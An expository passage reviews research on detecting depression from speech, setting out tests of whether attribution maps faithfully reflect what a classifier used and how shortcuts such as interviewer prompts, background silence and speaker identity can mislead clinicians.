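Timing may be a better guide than pitch. *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features* compared speech with clinicians' ratings of severity. People with more severe depression spoke more slowly (a correlation of −0.38), paused for longer (0.30) and took longer to respond (0.46). Individually, these measures account for about 14%, 9% and 21% of the variation in severity (the squared correlations).

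In *A multimodal dialog approach*, the effect sizes for the share of time spent pausing were larger, at 0.99 when people talked about fear and 0.75 when they talked about secrets. These are probably somewhat inflated, because the table lists only features that had passed a test of statistical significance. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* describes the earlier evidence on speaking rate and pausing as inconclusive, because many studies are small and don't include clinical samples.

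Pause measurements can also mislead when recordings differ in length. In the negative stories from the two German clinics, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds on average and healthy people for 17, but the patients' recordings lasted 81 seconds and the healthy people's 31. Pauses took up about 58% of the patients' recordings and 56% of the healthy people's. The patients paused for longer in total mostly because they told longer stories. That is surprising, because researchers more often find that depressed people say less.

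The Edinburgh models are poorly suited to using some of the better timing cues. Response time had the strongest correlation with severity, but it can't be measured in video diaries because nobody asks the speaker questions. The models probably also lose the pauses between sentences, though not those within them. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed training a sound-only model to see whether pauses would stand out on its maps. The 2025 model uses only sound, but the findings they describe from it concern loudness and pitch.

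### From a group difference to one patient

All these findings compare averages, but a nurse assesses one patient at a time. The video-watching task in *Acoustic differences between healthy and depressed people* had the largest loudness effect. Loudness in that task averaged 0.16 for depressed people (standard deviation about 0.16) and 0.38 for healthy people (about 0.17). If loudness follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen depressed person would be quieter than a randomly chosen healthy one about 83% of the time.

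That difference is large for this field, but it supports only a weak conclusion about an individual. Suppose a nurse treats everyone below the midpoint, 0.27, as quiet. She would pick out about 75% of the depressed people and 26% of the others. In a population where 5% are depressed, only about 13% of the people she picked out would be depressed. So an explanation such as "low loudness in the highlighted speech" gives the nurse a reason to ask questions, much as the label did, but little help in judging whether the label is right.

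Comparing a patient with their own earlier recordings may work better, because it removes lasting differences in how loudly people speak. In *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, patients spoke faster and paused for less time when their depression was milder. Uy and colleagues describe repeated recordings in which voice features tracked changes within a person, but models applied to new patients did little better than chance. For this comparison, the nurse would need a recording of the man from when he was well, preferably made with the same phone at the same distance.

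## Testing whether a map reflects what the model used

A nurse can play the recording to confirm that the patient said the highlighted words, but this doesn't show whether those words affected the label. There are four common ways to test whether they did.

| Test | Procedure | If the map does badly | If the map does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove the highlighted input and compare with removing the same amount at random | The highlighting is no better than chance for this model | The highlighted input affected the score more than other input did |
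| Random weights | Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again | The map stays the same, so it doesn't depend on what the model learned | The map depends on the model but may still be wrong |
| Retraining | Train the model again from a different random start | The same recording gets the same label but a different map | The map is repeatable but may be wrong every time |
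| Second method | Compute a map of the same prediction by another method | The maps conflict, so a reader can't rely on either yet | The two methods may share a fault |

Only the removal test measures faithfulness directly. It is also the one that the Edinburgh group ran on its 2025 model.

### Removing the highlighted input

Researchers run the removal test in two directions. In deletion, they mask the highlighted input and measure how far the score falls. In insertion, they start from a masked recording, put back the highlighted input, and measure how far the score recovers. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, a study of a dementia classifier, write both effects as differences in P, the probability the model gives to the diagnosis:

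deletion effect = P(original) − P(highlighted input masked)

insertion effect = P(highlighted input restored) − P(masked start)

Suppose the program gives the man in the invented recording a depression probability of 0.80, and masking "not", "sleeping" and "can't" lowers it to 0.55. The deletion effect is 0.25. With the whole transcript masked, the probability is 0.45, and putting back only those three words raises it to 0.68, so the insertion effect is 0.23. (The insertion test has to start with more than the highlighted words masked, because otherwise the two formulas give the same number.)

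Neither number means much alone, since masking any three words damages the transcript. The tester masks three random words, repeats this perhaps a hundred times, and compares the results. If masking random words lowers the probability by 0.04 on average and never by more than 0.12, the model relied unusually heavily on the highlighted words. If it typically lowers the probability by 0.25 too, the model relied on the highlighted words no more than on others. If masking the highlighted words raises the probability, those words counted against the label.

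The random control should match the highlighted input in everything except the highlighting. For sound, this includes the total duration and how closely the strips are clustered. Removing twenty neighbouring strips of 20 milliseconds can delete a whole word, whereas removing twenty scattered strips leaves most words recognisable. The control should also contain as much voice as the highlighted input, because some strips chosen purely at random will fall on pauses.

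### Results on pictures and on questions about pictures

When Chefer and colleagues introduced the gradient-weighted method, they ran removal tests on models that included a Vision Transformer (ViT) and LXMERT. The ViT classifies photographs and has much the same design as the AST network in the Edinburgh models. LXMERT answers questions about pictures and combines words and image regions through cross-attention, as the 2023 Edinburgh model does with words and sound. They tested LXMERT on 10,000 randomly chosen questions.

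They removed input step by step, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and recorded the model's accuracy at each step. Each score below is the area under the resulting accuracy curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. This area differs from the AUC used earlier to rate classifiers. If a map is good, the score is low when the most relevant input is removed first and high when it is removed last.

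| Input removed | Map | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (ViT) | Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Photograph (ViT) | Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Photograph (ViT) | Gradient-weighted | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 |
| Question words (LXMERT) | Raw attention | 32.56 | 38.32 | 5.76 |
| Question words (LXMERT) | Rollout | 39.29 | 32.05 | −7.24 |
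| Question words (LXMERT) | Gradient-weighted | 21.61 | 48.70 | 27.09 |
| Image regions (LXMERT) | Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 7.17 |
| Image regions (LXMERT) | Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 1.41 |
| Image regions (LXMERT) | Gradient-weighted | 51.10 | 63.24 | 12.14 |

The published scores don't include a random removal order, but the gap partly makes up for this. If a ranking were unrelated to what the model used, removing input from the top or from the bottom would hurt performance about equally, and the gap would be close to zero. By this measure, the gradient-weighted maps clearly contain information about the model, and they beat both alternatives in all three tests. Rollout did worse than chance on the question words, because LXMERT lost accuracy faster when the words that rollout ranked lowest were removed first.

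The advantage over rollout is large for LXMERT but modest for ViT. The sound-only Edinburgh model has no cross-attention, so it is more comparable to ViT than to LXMERT.

LXMERT's scores for image regions vary little because it can answer many questions from the wording alone, even without the picture. Similarly, in a depression model that receives both words and sound, masking the highlighted sound might hardly change the label because the words are enough. To learn anything about the sound map, a tester would need to check the model's score as well as its label, or mask the words too.

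The Edinburgh cross-attention formula drops the original's text-side factor but keeps its image-side factor. These tests suggest that this change may have little effect, since removing both factors lowered LXMERT's image scores only from 51.10 to 50.57 and from 63.24 to 62.18. But Chefer and colleagues give LXMERT's use of just 36 image regions as a reason for the small differences. A spectrogram has many more patches, so the effect may be larger there.

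A map can be accurate on average but wrong about whether a particular item raised or lowered the model's confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore checked direction separately in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each input, they removed the item with the largest weight and measured the change in the model's confidence in its own answer. If the map marks the item as supporting the answer but confidence rises without it, they count a violation. They applied the test to nine explanation methods, including Chefer and colleagues' method, on six kinds of task.

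Most methods produced violations. Raw attention was among the worst, and multiplying it by gradients greatly reduced the violations but usually didn't eliminate them. Four standard measures of faithfulness failed to detect them. In a depression map, this check would catch a case like the sentence about the sister's phone calls if that sentence ranked highest. It received a positive score even though it counted against depression on balance.

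### The test on speech

In 2025, Deng and colleagues tested the sound-only model on its development set. They removed whole sentences in order of relevance, ten at a time. In a second version, they removed only the frames (strips of sound) whose scaled relevance score was above 0.3. For comparison, they removed random sentences, and random frames making up 30% of each relevant sentence.

Removing the relevant strips lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. Removing the relevant sentences lowered it only slightly more than removing random ones, and most of that difference was in the first ten.

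The result for strips favors the maps, but the comparison is flawed because the two removals may take out different numbers of strips. The targeted removal takes out every strip that scores above 0.3, while the random control takes out 30% of the strips. After min–max scaling, 0.3 means three-tenths of the way from the lowest score in the sentence to the highest, and any share of the strips can lie above that point. A typical sentence of 5.5 seconds has about 275 strips, so the random control removes about 83. If 60% of the strips score above 0.3, the targeted removal takes out 165, and accuracy would probably fall further even if the map were meaningless. If only 10% do, it takes out about 28, and the result is stronger evidence for the map than it appears. Deng and colleagues don't report what share of the strips score above 0.3.

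A simple fix would be to count the strips above 0.3 in each sentence and remove the same number at random. The random strips would also need to contain the same amount of voice, because a map that highlighted speech and left out pauses would easily outperform random strips without showing which speech the model relied on.

The result for sentences is weaker, and clinicians would see the ranking of sentences first. The difference is two percentage points of accuracy, or about three of the 142 recordings in the development set, so chance could account for it. Sentences may still vary in importance, as Deng and colleagues infer from this difference.

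The map may rank the sentences poorly, or the model may use something present in every sentence. If the model uses quiet speech, for example, any ten sentences from a quiet speaker would support the prediction about as well as any other ten, because the person speaks quietly in most of them. The ranking could then be correct even though the sentences barely differ in importance. Under either explanation, a nurse would be wrong to treat the top five sentences as the reason for the label.

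Accuracy also misses any change in score that doesn't cross the decision threshold. Deng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.527, so a speaker whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still counts as depressed. The lowest accuracy was 47.18%, or 67 of the 142 recordings, which is close to the result of calling everyone depressed (73 right) or everyone normal (69 right). If the intact model got about 101 right, as the published counts suggest, the test could only show a loss of about 34 correct predictions. Reporting the average change in score would use every recording.

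Deng and colleagues don't specify which score they used to compute the maps for normal speakers in the removal test. In their acoustic comparison, they used the "normal" score for normal speakers who were correctly classified. If they used the "depressed" score for everyone in the removal test, removing highlighted strips from a normal speaker would tend to make the model more confident in a correct "normal" label. Accuracy would then fall only among the depressed speakers, and the test would understate the effect of the highlighted strips.

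Deng and colleagues claimed that clinicians can verify the 2023 model's predictions, but they based this claim on maps of a single true positive. The 2025 test can't make up for this limited evidence, because the 2023 model also uses words and cross-attention.

### Highlighted words in a dementia classifier

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied deletion and insertion to a closely related clinical task. Their models predict whether a person has dementia from a transcript of that person describing a picture of a boy taking cookies in a kitchen. The main model receives the transcript followed by an unfinished sentence about the patient's diagnosis and predicts the missing word. The researchers compared it with two ordinary BERT classifiers, one of which also receives the unfinished sentence but predicts from the [CLS] token.

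The study trained each model five times and tested it on 48 people. The fill-in model had the highest average accuracy, 0.83, against 0.81 for each of the others. The study then ranked the words by Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, and masked or restored the words that pushed the prediction most towards dementia. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of dementia for three shares of highlighted words.

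| Model | Deletion, 5% | 20% | 50% | Insertion, 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in model | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary classifier with the added sentence | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

All these numbers should be positive if the highlighted words support a dementia prediction. The fill-in model was the most accurate of the three but had the least faithful word map. Masking the top 5% of its highlighted words lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than one percentage point, about half the effect's standard deviation across training runs (0.016). Restoring highlighted words lowered the probability instead of raising it.

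The highlighted words also made little clinical sense. "Reach", "out", "something" and "cookies" were among the words that favoured dementia, while "okay", "lid" and "uh" counted against it. Most of these words come from the picture or are common in any conversation.

The ordinary classifiers did better, particularly on insertion, and they are more like the text part of the 2023 Edinburgh model because they predict from BERT's [CLS] token. But even their deletion effects were small, and without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to judge how much the highlighting contributed to the positive results. Restoring half of any set of words to a masked transcript could change the prediction. The study also tested Integrated Gradients, not gradient-weighted attention, so we can't infer from its results how the Edinburgh maps would do. The results do show that a clinical classifier can have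 respectable accuracy while its word map fails the test, which is a good reason to test each new model.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

A model trained on complete recordings may respond oddly to damaged ones. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that their results at 50% may partly reflect this, since a transcript with half of the highlighted words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data.

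The problem is worse for speech because every way of removing sound puts something else in its place. If a tester replaces "I'm not sleeping" with silence, the man seems to pause for an extra second, and a model that treats long pauses as a sign of depression may raise his score. The deletion effect would then be negative even though the model had used the words. Cutting the sound out and joining the ends avoids the pause but makes the speech faster and may leave a click.

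Liu and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in text and images by removing items in three ways: cutting them out, replacing them with a neutral placeholder, and setting their attention weights to zero. They then averaged the results. For speech, reporting each result separately would probably be more informative, because a finding that appears only when segments are replaced with silence is likely an effect of the silence itself.

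Redundant cues cause a different error. Suppose the man's two complaints each nearly suffice for the label:

| Complaints left in the recording | Depression probability |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sleeping" and "I can't get started on anything" | 0.90 |
| "I'm not sleeping" only | 0.85 |
| "I can't get started on anything" only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting either complaint alone lowers the probability by only 0.05, so neither would seem to matter much in a deletion test. Deleting both lowers it by 0.60. Insertion works better here, since restoring either complaint to a recording with neither raises the probability by 0.55. This is why it helps to run both tests, and to remove highlighted items in groups as well as one at a time.

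In audio, the same cue can be present throughout the recording. If the model relies on a low, quiet voice, deleting any 5% of the speech will change the prediction little, even if the map is accurate. A small change is therefore weak evidence against the map unless the tester also deletes much larger amounts, which makes the recording less natural.

### Giving the model random weights

The loudest parts of a voice stand out on a spectrogram, and a map that marked only those parts would look sensible for any speaker and any model. The map in the 2023 example highlighted high-intensity harmonics, so it is worth comparing with a map from an untrained network, which might look the same.

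In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed a test for this problem in image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computed a new map after each step. Once every layer is random, nothing the network learned remains, so a map that still looks the same can't be explaining what it had learned.

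In a second version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned what the classes look like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. For depression, a tester would shuffle the labels "depressed" and "normal" among the training speakers.

The maps from simple gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, changed substantially in these tests. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using a model.

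The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had become random, but the signs of its scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero for this method as soon as the last layer is random. Someone comparing the two maps by eye would have missed the change, so a tester should compare the scores numerically, before any rescaling into colours.

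Later work showed that researchers can read too much into either a pass or a failure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. If each picture contains a single digit on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, and this similarity doesn't mean the method is flawed. They built tasks in which the two networks should differ, such as pairs of photographs where only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and simple gradients both passed on these tasks. They conclude that passing is necessary but may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

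A recording of one person in a quiet room is like the digit on an empty background. Maps from a trained model and a random model may both highlight the voice and skip the silence, so a fair test would compare only the scores of strips that contain speech.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this test and the removal test disagreed. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly with random weights but clearly outperformed simple gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy.

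Binder and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the random-weights test. First, it rewards noisy methods. A map of pure noise does very well because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Second, a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a speech model discard a faint hum, the upper layers can't use it, so the map shouldn't highlight the hum before or after they are randomised. Skip connections also carry information past the randomised layers. In one image network with skip connections, the class scores before and after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer were still clearly correlated.

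Transformers have skip connections throughout, so a gradient-weighted map would probably keep some of its pattern until most layers were randomized. But if the map hardly changed even with every layer randomized, that would disqualify it as evidence of what the model used. Deng and colleagues could run this test without collecting new recordings.

### Training the model again

Training starts with at least some of a model's weights set to random numbers. In the 2025 Edinburgh model, these include the weights in the last three layers of AST. A developer who trains the model twice on the same recordings therefore gets two slightly different models. When the two agree on a label, a nurse might reasonably expect them to give similar explanations.

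Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They call it reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement gives the same answer, and distinguish it from validity, which largely overlaps with faithfulness. They trained the speech network wav2vec2 with nine random seeds on each of three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, recognising which of 40 people is speaking, and recognising the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% throughout, and the nine versions nearly always gave the same answer.

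For each recording, the researchers measured how much of the highest-scoring 20% of the input in one version was also in the top 20% of another. Nine versions give 36 pairs. Two random selections of this size would overlap by 20% on average. In a recording with 500 stretches of sound, for example, each selection would contain 100 stretches, and an average of 20 would appear in both by chance.

Agreement didn't exceed 50% for most tasks, even with Integrated Gradients, which was generally the most reliable method. LIME, which changes many parts of the input at random and fits a simple model to the results, barely exceeded chance on very short stretches. Averaging the scores within each word afterwards didn't help.

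Masking whole words directly helped only for the spoken commands, where predictions depend on particular words and there is little room for disagreement about which ones matter. Agreement was lower for the location than for the action and the object, which Shen and colleagues suggest may be due to redundant words. For gender and speaker identity, where the evidence runs through the whole recording, they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input.

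Depression detection could resemble either task, depending on what the model uses. A model that uses a transcript and responds to "depression" or "not sleeping" resembles the command task, so its word maps may be fairly stable. A model that uses only sound is probably closer to speaker recognition. Shen and colleagues didn't test gradient-weighted attention, so the Edinburgh maps may be more or less reliable than these figures suggest.

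Faithful maps can also show low agreement, because two versions of a model may use different cues and still return the same label. Shen and colleagues assume that similar models use comparable cues, which is plausible at 99% accuracy but less so for a depression model at 71%. A fair test on depression would use only the recordings that all versions label alike and run the removal test on each version. If the maps differ, the versions use different cues when each map passes for its own version, but the disagreement comes from the mapping method when most maps fail.

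Either explanation limits what the nurse can learn from the map. If one version highlights the man's remark about sleep and the next highlights his mention of his sister, each map shows at most what one version of one program used, so she can't treat the highlighted sentence as the feature of his speech that marks him as depressed.

### Comparing two methods

Comparing two scoring methods takes less work than retraining. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde computed a second set of word scores for their fill-in model with SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by masking many combinations of words. They took the ten words that Integrated Gradients ranked as most in favour of dementia and the ten most against it. The two methods gave the same direction for 11 of these 20 words, when 10 matches would be expected by chance. For example, "cookies" counted towards dementia with one method and away from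 it with the other.

Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the Integrated Gradients scores were averages over five training runs, while the SHAP scores came from one. But both methods gave high scores to the same broad kinds of words, mostly vocabulary from the picture and conversational fillers, so a reader who looked only for general themes would have thought they agreed.

Two methods can produce different maps without either being wrong if they measure different things, as the earlier example of two inputs and their minimum showed. Two gradient-based methods can also agree because both miss the same cue, which can happen where small changes to the input barely change the model's score. The most useful check on a gradient-weighted map is therefore a method that works differently, such as masking one sentence at a time and recording the change in score. Where the two maps conflict,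 the tester can mask the disputed sentences together and see how the prediction changes.

### What a passed test allows a clinician to conclude

Most published results are averages over many recordings, but a nurse needs to know whether the map is reliable for one patient. For example, if masking the highlighted speech lowers the depression score by 0.10 for 90 patients and raises it by 0.20 for the other 10, the score falls by 0.07 on average. The map seems to pass the test, even though for one patient in ten it highlights speech that lowered the score.

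A program could avoid this by running the removal test on each new recording. It would mask the highlighted words in the man's recording, then mask 200 random selections of similar words, and print both results beside the map. If only 3 of the 200 random selections lowered the score as much as the highlighted words did, the nurse would have reasonable evidence that those words mattered to his label. This takes about 200 extra predictions, which is practical for one patient. Unnatural input and redundant cues would still be problems, so a poor result would be harder to interpret than a good one.

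If a map passes the test with a properly matched control, that is evidence that this version of the model, on recordings like those tested, depended more on the highlighted input than on a similar amount of other input. The nurse can then reasonably start with the highlighted sentences when she looks for the basis for the label, but she shouldn't assume that the model ignored everything else. The developer should repeat the test after retraining the model or moving it from video diaries to a clinic.

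This test checks only whether the map reflects what the model used. Masking the word "depression" might well lower the score of the woman who talked about her brother, in which case her map would pass the test even though she isn't depressed.

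## Finding predictions that rest on the wrong cues

The error with the woman who talked about her brother was easy to catch, because anyone who plays the highlighted sentence can hear whose depression she means. A clinician is much less likely to notice an error when the model relies on a cue that looks like a medical reason, or on one that nobody can hear. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in one dataset but isn't a sign of the condition. Even when a map accurately shows that the model relied on a shortcut, a nurse who trusts the map will accept the label for a bad reason.

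### Classifying patients without hearing them

The best-documented example comes from DAIC-WOZ, the collection of interviews with PHQ-8 labels. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated character on a screen. A person in another room controls her and chooses her lines from 191 fixed prompts, ranging from "uh huh" to questions about sleep. The 189 participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area.

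Many researchers give their models both sides of these conversations because they think the questions help to interpret the answers. Such models have tended to score higher. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that models could infer the label from Ellie's prompts. They trained each of two text classifiers twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. One was a Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents. The other was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and learns a probability of depression for every word.

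They trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on 35, of which 12 were with depressed participants. Each F1 score below is the average of the scores for the two classes. The error counts in the last column follow from the printed scores.

| Model | Words it received | F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
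| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |
| Two graph networks that must both flag the person | Both | 0.90 | 3 |

Models given only Ellie's words did at least as well as models given only the participants' words. For the graph network the difference is a single interview, which is poor evidence that Ellie's words are more informative than the participants', but it is worrying that they are informative at all.

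Burdisso and colleagues helped explain this by highlighting the words that the graph network associated with depression in every interview. The participants' keywords were scattered throughout, while Ellie's were concentrated in a narrow band after the halfway point. This band appeared in almost all the interviews with depressed people and far fewer of the others, and in most cases Ellie was asking about past mental health problems. The researchers then trained the Longformer separately on the first and second halves of Ellie's side of the interviews. It reached an F1 of 0.60 with the first half and 0.84 with the second, the same as with her whole side.

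Ellie may ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed with depression, but she asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" only if they say yes, so the follow-up question reveals their answer. In one excerpt, the participant describes being diagnosed at about age ten and says they haven't been to therapy since their teens. The model used only four of Ellie's questions, all from this part of the interview.

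The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, but the participant in this interview was talking about childhood. A nurse who saw "do you still go to therapy now" highlighted on the map would still have good reason to accept the label, because the words are about mental health, they can be heard in the recording, and masking them would probably lower the score. A past diagnosis presumably makes current depression more likely, so the cue is somewhat informative. But it mostly identifies people who already have a diagnosis, and they need screening least.

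The problem could be worse in a clinic, where a nurse who suspects depression asks more questions about mood and past treatment. If the program has learned to respond to such questions, it returns "depressed" partly because of her suspicion, and she mistakes the label for an independent second opinion.

The same map could also reveal the problem if it showed who was speaking. A nurse who saw that every highlighted line was Ellie's would know something was wrong, whatever the lines were about. Speaker labels would be easy to add to any map of a conversation.

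Still, highlighting was only partly responsible for this finding. Burdisso and colleagues already suspected the prompts, and the interviewer-only scores confirmed this before the team looked at any keywords. The highlights also came from learned word probabilities rather than attention maps.

### Interviewers in two more collections

Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison on three collections in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026). E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 interviews, with a fully automatic version of the interviewer. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italians, 64 of whom clinicians judged to be depressed, and its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table gives F1 scores on the development sets, except for ANDROIDS, where it gives five-fold averages.

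| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The DAIC-WOZ results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the bias is consistent across datasets and types of model. In 2024, the Longformer made four fewer errors with Ellie's words than with the participants', but in the 2026 run on the same 35 interviews, the scores imply a difference of one error. On the 47 held-out test interviews, the Longformer did much worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). The graph network did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62) than with the participants' (0.59), but both scores were 0.26 lower than on the development set, which the researchers had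 used to choose the settings. On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'.

The effect is by far the largest on ANDROIDS. It is also hardest to explain there, because the graph network concentrated on questions an interviewer could ask anyone, about family, work and how the person had spent the past week. Perhaps the interviewers knew who was a patient, or had to ask more questions of people who said little.

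Some of the 0.98 could come from the participants after all. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between a participant's utterances as the interviewer's turns and ran speech recognition on them. They did the same for E-DAIC, where one of the resulting "interviewer" lines reads "Thanks for watching!" An interviewer wouldn't say this, so the software probably produced it from silence or noise. If ANDROIDS has many such lines, the interviewer's transcript also records how often the participant paused.

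Leaving out the interviewer's words is sensible, but it doesn't remove everything the questions reveal. A participant who answers "about ten years old" to Ellie's follow-up question gives away much the same information as the question. Watawana and colleagues take it as a good sign that the participant-only models drew on words from the whole conversation, but words spread across an interview aren't necessarily evidence of depression.

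### When the label comes from the same words

The Edinburgh models avoid the interviewer problem because vlogs have no interviewer. But D-Vlog's annotators labeled speakers by what they said about themselves and did not diagnose them, so a map that highlights "my depression is back" shows only that the model's prediction matches the annotators' judgment.

This circularity also hides errors. Suppose 50 of 100 vloggers are depressed. Thirty of the depressed people say on camera that they are depressed, and so do five people who aren't. The annotators label those 35 videos "depressed". A model that only detects such statements would match all 100 labels and appear perfect. Compared with a proper clinical interview, it would be right about 75 people and miss 20 of the 50 who are depressed.

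Attention maps can't reveal this. The maps for the 35 flagged videos would be faithful, plausible and easy to check against the recording, and a nurse would have no flag to question for the 20 missed speakers.

Models that work this way have a reasonable defence, because clinicians also rely mainly on what patients tell them. A statement such as "I've been depressed since March" is highly relevant evidence, and it would be strange for a classifier to ignore it. A program that finds such a statement in a long conversation and shows it to a busy nurse could be useful, even if it does nothing else.

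But this makes the program a search tool, and developers should evaluate it as one. Good results on D-Vlog are weak evidence that it would find patients who never mention depression. To test that, researchers need labels that come from somewhere other than the recording. DAIC-WOZ takes its labels from a separate questionnaire, and ANDROIDS uses clinicians' diagnoses. ANDROIDS also includes recordings in which every participant reads the same short story, so a model trained on them can't rely on what people disclose.

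### Silence that gives the answer away

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary body language. Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found an example in the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture.

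They trained the speech network wav2vec 2.0 on whole recordings, on the participants' speech, and on the silent stretches alone. They joined the silent stretches into one piece, which removed information about how long each pause lasted. They did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same task, then repeated everything after removing steady background noise and evening out the volume. The table gives accuracy in percent.

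| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

In the original Pitt recordings, silence distinguished patients from healthy people better than any other evidence did. Cleaning the recordings removed most of that advantage but hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't destroy much useful speech. Silence likely had this advantage because the two groups' recordings differ in background noise or other recording conditions.

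Another of their tests is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the model detects disease. They trained the network on the participants' speech, then tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer the label of the person being interviewed. It was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may talk differently to people with dementia, but the shared background noise is a simpler explanation.

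A faithful map of the Pitt model might well highlight silence. A doctor who knows that people with Alzheimer's disease pause to search for words would find this convincing. The same could happen with depression, since a highlighted pause doesn't show whether the model used the length of the pause or the room noise during it.

It is less clear whether depression recordings have this problem. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran similar tests on five clinical collections, including E-DAIC. They converted the sound into numbers in three ways and trained a simple classifier on each. The weighted F1 scores for depression were 0.67, 0.66 and 0.74 with silence alone, and 0.66, 0.75 and 0.74 with the full recordings.

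About three-quarters of E-DAIC's participants aren't depressed, so a program that calls everyone "not depressed" gets a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Two of the three silence models did no better than that, and the third did somewhat better, on a test set of roughly 55 people. These results are weak evidence that silence is as good as speech or that the models use a shortcut, and almost equally weak evidence that the speech models had learned anything about depression.

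Jouaiti and Ma's results for other conditions are clearer. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, they could predict from silence alone where a recording was made, with an F1 of 0.89. If one site records more patients than another, a model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the site. In TORGO, a set of recordings for research on slurred speech, the most important features related to loudness, which depends on the microphone as well as the speaker. After they evened out the volume, silence alone still gave an F1 of 0.92. Adjusting the volume may therefore not be enough of a precaution for a model like the 2025 Edinburgh one, whose maps pointed to quieter speech.

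### Recognising the speaker

A network can also base its prediction on who is speaking, as Yeh and colleagues showed by testing one on people whose voices it had learned in training. Using different speakers for training and testing solves this for a published test, but clinics see the same patients again. If a developer trains a program on a clinic's earlier recordings, the program may label a man "depressed" in September because it learned his voice in March, when he was ill. The map would highlight stretches of his voice, as the nurse expects, so it may not reveal the mistake.

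Yeh and colleagues tried to stop their network from relying on speaker identity by penalising it whenever its representations made the speaker easy to identify. With the same speakers in training and testing, speaker identification fell from 91% to 67%, but depression accuracy only fell from 97.7% to 94.8%. On new speakers, the penalty raised depression accuracy from 58.7% to 62.4%. The network apparently still had plenty of information about who was talking. Another of their models could hardly identify speakers, and its depression accuracy stayed between about 55% and 67% whether or not the speakers had appeared in training.

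### Do people spot a shortcut they aren't looking for?

Researchers rarely know in advance which shortcut a model has learned, so it matters whether explanations reveal unexpected ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers in which they had planted a shortcut. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child in one age group, so the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones.

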